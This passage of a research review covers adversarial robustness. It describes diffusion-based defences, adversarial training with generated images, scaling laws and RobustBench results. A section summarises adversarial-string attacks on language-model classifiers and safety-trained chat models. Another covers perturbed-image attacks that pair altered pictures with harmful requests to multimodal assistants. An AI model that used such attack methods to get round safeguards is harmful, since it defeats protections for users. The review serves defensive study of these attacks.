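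Only the small classifier needs training, and it never sees an attacked image, so the method is cheap.

On ImageNet, the linear version classified 61.9% of clean images correctly and 46.3% under 10-step PGD. The attention version scored 74.3% on clean images and 39.0% under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the best linear version in the main comparison fell from 72% to 49% under 20-step PGD, while an ordinary vision transformer fell from 97.9% to 0.3%. Yagoda and colleagues also compared their method with networks trained on attacks during pretraining but not afterwards. Those networks scored only 3% to 18% under attack, so a second stage without attacks can leave little of the robustness the first was meant to provide.

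Mean average precision measures object detection on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, by rewarding detectors for finding the right objects in the right places. One detector built on frozen features scored 59.2 on clean images, 36.5 when the attack targeted the labels and 43.6 when it targeted the locations. Another scored 58.5 on clean images and between 25.6 and 30.6 under three attacks. After adversarial training, the second detector scored 57.0 on clean images and between 56.3 and 57.2 under attack. The attacks had almost no effect after this training, either because the detector had become very robust or because the attacks themselves had stopped working.

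Yagoda and colleagues say that their accuracies stay below those of the best adversarially trained networks, and offer the method as an alternative that needs less compute. Even this more modest claim is doubtful, because they don't state the perturbation budget and some of the CIFAR-10 results conflict. One attention version kept 44% accuracy under a version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack, but 56% under the full AutoAttack, which can't happen if both tests use the same images and budget and the model is deterministic. Two linear versions kept 41% and 60% under that PGD attack but only 5% and 4% under AutoAttack, so they had almost no robustness.

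The noise added in the first step may explain some of the apparent robustness. In the attention version, accuracy under PGD rose from 2% to 25% to 39% as the noise level went from 10 to 30 to 90, while clean accuracy fell from 88% to 73%. More noise may remove more of the attack, but it also makes the gradient more random. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* separated these effects by averaging the gradient over the noise. This reduced one attention version's AutoAttack accuracy from a reported 46.0% to 17.3%, so randomness accounted for well over half of its apparent robustness.

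The same researchers then fixed the noise, which left nothing random to average, and trained a linear classifier on the features of another diffusion model. The classifier withstood small changes better than an ordinary network, but it needed adversarial training to be competitive. This result is roughly consistent with the comparison of objectives.

### Pretraining as a starting point

Pretraining looks much more useful when adversarial training follows it. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 2019) adversarially trained a classifier on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for only five passes through the training data. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch, and clean accuracy was almost the same.

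They pretrained the network on ordinary classification with adversarial attacks, not on a generative task. Pretraining without the attacks gave no substantial robustness. When they froze every layer except the last and adversarially trained only that one, accuracy under attack was still 46.6%, so the features must have been robust before the network saw any CIFAR-10 images.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, asked how much a generative first stage adds. Their method puts attacks into masked pretraining. The attacker alters the visible patches to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and the network learns to redraw the clean image anyway. With E for the part that encodes the image and D for the part that redraws it, the objective is roughly

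$$\min_{E,D}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big\|D(E(x+\delta)) - x\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, I\big(x+\delta;\, E(x+\delta)\big)$$

The last term measures how much information the code keeps about the attacked input. Penalising it is meant to make the encoder discard the attack's changes and keep the content of the original image.

The table shows results for a small vision transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The fine-tuning column gives the number of attack steps used in adversarial training.

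| Pretraining | Adversarial fine-tuning | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 step, 100 epochs | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Labels, no attacks | 1 step, 100 epochs | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| MAE, no attacks | 1 step, 100 epochs | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | 1 step, 100 epochs | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| MIMIR | 2 steps, 100 epochs | 70.8% | 38.2% |
| MIMIR | 2 steps with automatic step size, 100 epochs | 68.8% | 42.9% |
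| MIMIR | 2 steps with automatic step size, 300 epochs | 71.0% | 46.1% |

MAE pretraining added about four points to robust accuracy, two more than pretraining with labels did, and the attacks and penalty in MIMIR added less than two further points. Better and longer adversarial fine-tuning then added nine. MAE is a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning even though it was the weakest of the five methods in the tests without adversarial training. Adversarial fine-tuning evidently corrects much of the MAE model's reliance on fine texture while keeping some of what the model learned about images.

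MIMIR seems to matter far more on CIFAR-10, probably mostly because it makes the vision transformer trainable at all. It raised an adversarially trained transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 53.2%. But transformers are hard to train from scratch on small datasets, with or without attacks, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that a large convolutional network reaches 55.3% with adversarial training and no pretraining.

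Pretraining also reduces the amount of adversarial fine-tuning needed afterward. Xu and colleagues found that 5 or 10 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning after MIMIR gave similar results to 100. On ImageNet, their version of Swin-L, a large transformer, reached 59.7% robust accuracy after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, while an earlier Swin-L reached 59.6% after 300. MIMIR's pretraining normally takes 800 epochs, but each needs relatively little compute because the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches, and developers can reuse the pretrained model for several tasks.

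The best kind of pretraining depends on how much fine-tuning follows. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets and tested them on clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions. With 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the best was a convolutional network pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet, which averaged 66% accuracy. Among transformers of a standard design, pretraining on the usual ImageNet gave 42% with labels and 36% with masked autoencoding (MAE). Masked pretraining isn't always worse, though. EVA-02, a newer transformer pretrained by filling in masked images from the larger collection, averaged 59% and came sixth among 80 combinations of network and training loss. With only five epochs, or with training limited to the last layer, the top three networks had already been trained on attacks before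 fine-tuning.

Diffusion models add little as a starting point. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, adversarially fine-tuning a diffusion network on CIFAR-10 gave 55.8% under AutoAttack, half a point more than the convolutional network trained from scratch, though its clean accuracy was three points higher. The researchers got more from the diffusion model by using it as a teacher. They trained the convolutional network adversarially and added a term that pulls its features h for the attacked image x̂ towards the frozen diffusion model's features for a noisy copy x_t of the clean one:

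$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} \;-\; \lambda \cos\big(g(h(\hat x)),\; h_{\text{diffusion}}(x_t)\big)$$

Here g is a small network that maps between the two sets of features. Robust accuracy rose to 57.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. On ImageNet, the same term raised one network's robust accuracy by 2.4 points and another's by 1.3, both initialized from strong pretraining without labels.

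The researchers also tested whether the benefit comes from the generative task or only from training on noise. They trained a network of the same design to classify noisy images and used it as the teacher. In runs that also used synthetic training images, robust accuracy was 64.1% with the diffusion teacher, 63.4% with no teacher and 62.6% with the noisy classifier. Learning to remove noise seems to help in a way that learning to classify noisy images doesn't, though the diffusion teacher added only 0.7 points over no teacher in this test. When the researchers used MAE, CLIP and a third model, all trained without denoising, as teachers, training collapsed within a few epochs.

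### Does size help language models?

A language model is also trained to reduce an average error, in this case the error in predicting the next piece of text. But its training data are enormous, and it would be useful if more of the same training eventually removed its weaknesses.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews, then attacked them by adding a short string of text to each input. They counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they share their training data and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

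On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were just as mixed, except that its larger chat models refused harmful requests under attack more reliably. The chat models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it.

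Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model on 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. For Pythia on spam, an attack strong enough to succeed half the time before adversarial training succeeded less than 10% of the time afterward. That training used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as pretraining.

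Size did make adversarial training more effective. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker put the string near the end of the input instead of at the very end, where it had always been in training. When the string came at the beginning, adversarial training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

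Other models that read text have a similar gap. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank search results or rate a chatbot's answers. Training them against word-swapping attacks made such attacks harder, but it did not reliably help against attacks that insert content, and sometimes it made those attacks more successful.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs on each side. For a model of fixed size, the computation A that an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate grows with the computation D spent on adversarial training roughly as

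$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If s were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the compute an attacker needs. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every size tested. The advantage shrank as models grew, and if that continued, very large models would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation from a small set of attacks on models of at most about 12 billion parameters. It is still the most hopeful result for scale, though it depends on adversarial training.

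Newer methods make this training cheaper by perturbing a model's internal representation of the words, so that the developer doesn't have to search for an attack in actual text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives more weight to the attacked examples that the model handles worst. In outline, it replaces the average of the losses L_i on n attacked examples with

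$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

This approaches the ordinary average as τ grows and the largest loss as τ shrinks. The method substantially lowered attack success rates and used resources comparable to those of earlier methods of this kind.

### Assistants that read images

An assistant that reads images usually joins two pretrained models. An image encoder, often CLIP, turns the picture into features, and a language model uses them to answer questions about the picture. The language model is generative, but CLIP isn't, because it was trained to match pictures to captions. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) found that the open assistant LLaVA had minimal robustness to perturbations of size 4/255 with the original CLIP, and was much more robust with encoders trained on attacked images at very large scale.

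Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, worked out which image encoders carry their robustness over to multimodal models. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and attacked the combined system on a range of recognition tasks. Encoders adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned web images did well, and much better than those adversarially trained only on ImageNet. A robust classifier therefore isn't necessarily a good basis for a robust multimodal model.

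They then trained LLaVA with the better encoders and compared it with versions whose encoders had been adversarially fine-tuned to stay close to the original CLIP. Under strong attacks, the models with the better encoders were 11.7 points more accurate on average at answering questions about images. Their captions scored 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. They also produced less toxic text when attackers paired altered images with harmful requests, although they had not been trained to resist such attacks.

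Malik and colleagues tried making strong random changes to images before assistants with the ordinary CLIP processed them. This raised the assistants' performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in that test knew the model's weights and not the random changes, so the attack was in effect transferred from an undefended copy. Averaging over the changes, as attackers have done with other random defences, might undo much of the gain.

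Adversarial training of the assistant itself helped only with a robust encoder, where it added 4.3 points on questions and 1.9 on captions. With the ordinary CLIP, it lowered performance both with and without attacks, probably because this training adjusts the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. If the encoder has already turned an attacked picture of a dog into the features of a cat, the language model has little information left to identify the dog.

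## What does generated data add to adversarial training?

Diffusion models have been most useful for robustness as a source of training images. Developers generate millions of images and run adversarial training on them. The finished classifier is an ordinary network that makes predictions at normal speed, without a diffusion model or randomness.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

Adversarial training overfits badly on CIFAR-10. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that fitted the whole training set even under attack but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so the overfitting mainly affected robustness.

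They then studied a simple model of the data to see whether a shortage of examples could explain this. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d features:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is a fixed vector whose entries are typically of size 1, z is random noise, and σ is on the order of d^{1/4}, so the noise in each feature is larger than the signal. A learner can estimate θ by averaging yx over n examples. One example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean inputs, because weak evidence from thousands of features adds up.

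But the estimate also contains noise of about σ/√n per feature, and an attacker who can change every feature by ε can exploit that noise. The correct class leads by about d, and the attack reduces the lead by about εdσ/√n. The attack therefore fails only when

$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of features, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can reduce the number needed for robustness by more than a logarithmic factor. But if the features take only two values, rounding each input removes the extra need for data, which may be why robustness is so much easier to learn on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

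The additional examples don't all need labels. A classifier gets an attacked input wrong only if it misclassifies the original or changes its answer under attack, so

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + P(\text{an attack changes the answer})$$

The last term doesn't involve the correct label. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a split of this kind to show that unlabelled images can make up much of the shortage. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in similar simple models, more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers before narrowing it.

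### New images from the same photographs

Extra photographs help in practice. By 2020, the best adversarially trained network that used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had a robust accuracy of 57.14% at 8/255. The same design reached 65.87% with added photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the extra photographs with generated ones:

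1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images.
2. Generate a million or more new images, and label them with the classifier.
3. Adversarially train a new network on a mixture of real and generated images.

If α is the share of real images and f is the classifier that supplies the labels, the new network minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, f(x))\Big]$$

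Both terms contain the attacker's maximum, so the network trains on attacked versions of the generated images too.

A generator trained only on the same images as the classifier can still help, because its samples fill the gaps between those images. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from a diffusion model and looked for the closest match to each among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The match was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often. Blends of pairs of training images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, mostly repeat what is already in the training set. Their closest match was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time.

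The table compares generators that each supplied a million images to the same network. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Blurry random images | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE (an autoencoder) | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
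| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.2 | 60.7% |

Even the blurry images, which came from fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to each class, seem to help a little, although ten runs without extra data had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the diffusion model but helps less. Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's images lay slightly closer to the training set, so variety seems to matter as well as realism. Label accuracy matters less than one might expect. The network still reached 58.2% when the labelling classifier was only 74% accurate.

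With 100 million diffusion images and longer training, a large network reached 66.10%, slightly more than the earlier network had achieved with extra real photographs. The gain on ImageNet was only 0.86 points. ImageNet already has more than a million training images, so data is probably less scarce there.

### More images and better images

Without extra data, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through training while it keeps rising on training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested three generators and found that only the diffusion model's images prevented this. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues measured how many generated images are needed to prevent it. They trained the same network for the same number of steps with different amounts of generated data, and tested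 each version with AutoAttack at its best point and at the end of training.

| Generated images | At the best point | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The number of training steps was fixed, so the improvement came from more varied images, not extra computation. Wang and colleagues think the gains level off because the network is too small to use more data. Short training probably also contributes, since these runs used only about 14 million generated images, leaving out most of the largest set. Training six times as long with larger batches and 20 million images raised the same network to 67.3%.

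The main change in "Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training" was to replace the older diffusion model with a better one, EDM. Trained with 50 million EDM images, a large network reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The previous records for networks without outside data were 66.11% and 34.64%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.74% to 93.25%.

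Wang and colleagues also varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps in the same generator. Increasing the steps from five to twenty took the images from poor (FID 35.5) to good (FID 1.8) and raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%.

The generator's training data also matters. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated data. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.4%, while adding a million from one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. Most of the larger gain probably came from the additional photographs used to train the second generator.

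### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They found that the loss under attack follows

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and A, a and b are fitted constants. B and E also depend on image quality, and better images lower both. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With good images, the best use of a hundred times more computation is to make both the network and the dataset about ten times larger.

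By this measure, the earlier record network was too large for its data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%. A larger one, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%. Another network, adversarially trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, so the original photographs add little to the classifier's training once the generator exists.

The fitted curve levels off at about 90%, even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, close to a billion times as many as the record network used. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that more data and computation won't solve the problem with current methods.

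Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the attacks could explain the missing 10%. Three members of their team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the record network. Assuming that people correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

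This gives a rough measure of Stanislav Fort's objection that some attacks change what people see. For this network, the objection applies to about 7% of the test set. Excluding those images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but they explain only about a quarter of its failures. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on only three testers, all from the same team, who also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images.

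### Adding the diffusion model's features

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) combines generated images with alignment, described earlier, which uses the diffusion model's features as a teacher. The table shows how much each adds to accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. A dash means the main experiments give no comparable result. The CIFAR-10 figure of 54.4% comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of the same network.

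| Dataset and network | Attacks only | With alignment | With generated images | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 1 million images | 54.4% | – | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3% | 57.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 50 million images | – | – | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | – | – | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | – | – | 36.5% | 37.4% |
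| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 49.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 53.0% | 54.9% | 55.5% |

Generated images add more than alignment in every comparison the table allows. They add nine points on CIFAR-10, compared with less than one for alignment, and three to five points on ImageNet, compared with one or two. For ConvNeXt-B, using both gives nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods help in different ways. Alignment adds only about 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet.

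Alignment has a clearer advantage against attacks that the networks didn't train on. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 2.0, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 kept 53.3% accuracy after plain adversarial training. Adding generated images lowered this to 50.8%, although they had improved robustness to the training attack. Adding alignment raised it to 55.8%.

The paper also questions whether image quality is the main reason generated data helps. It cites earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and finds that training on them concentrates class information in fewer directions of the network's feature space. This is still a hypothesis, and it has to be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that better images from the same generator made networks more robust.

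### The leading models

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a list of models, the newest from 2024. The highest robust accuracy on the list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). For ImageNet at 4/255 it is 59.68%, from a large transformer pretrained with MIMIR (2024). The February 2026 method's best results are lower, at 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet, though its ImageNet networks are smaller than the leading model.

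At least six of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries were trained on images generated by diffusion models. The other four modify or combine existing networks, whose names and designs suggest that they were as well. Two of the ten combine several networks, probably ones trained on generated data, and seem to do so mainly for clean accuracy. The better of these two scores 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% under attack, while Wang and colleagues' single network scores 93.25% and 70.69%. The only CIFAR-10 entry labelled as an ensemble, three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from 2020, ranks 67th of 76, with 51.56% under attack.

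On ImageNet, one of the top ten entries combines two networks, and none comes from a paper about generated data. The February 2026 results suggest generated data may be a missed opportunity there, since four million generated images improved ConvNeXt-B by about five points.

The RobustBench ranking doesn't show how adversarial training compares with every other defence, because it generally excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation for each input. This rules out DiffPure and the robust diffusion classifier. The maintainers exclude such defences because they often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

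### Generated images without attacks

In their main experiments, Gowal, Wang, Bartoldson and their colleagues train networks on attacked versions of the generated images. None of these experiments includes a network trained on the same images without attacks, so they don't directly measure the effect of generated data without adversarial training.

Indirect evidence suggests that generated data does very little for robustness without adversarial training. RobustBench lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with 0.00% robust accuracy on ImageNet, although it trained on more than a million real photographs. Training on generated imitations of 50,000 smaller photographs is unlikely to do better. The overfitting results show that adversarial training by itself makes a network resist attacks on its training images, and that adding generated images helps this resistance carry over to new ones.

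In theory, enough data could make a classifier robust without training it on attacks. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, averaging enough examples gives a robust classifier because the attacker can change each feature by at most a quarter of its typical signal. In the example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker could change each weak feature by twice its signal, and even a perfect model of the data failed. Photographs probably contain many such weak features.

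Researchers could test this directly by retraining Wang and colleagues' network on the same million images without the attacks, then running AutoAttack on it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training step takes about a ninth as much compute as an adversarial one, so the test would need relatively little. The network's robust accuracy would probably be close to zero.
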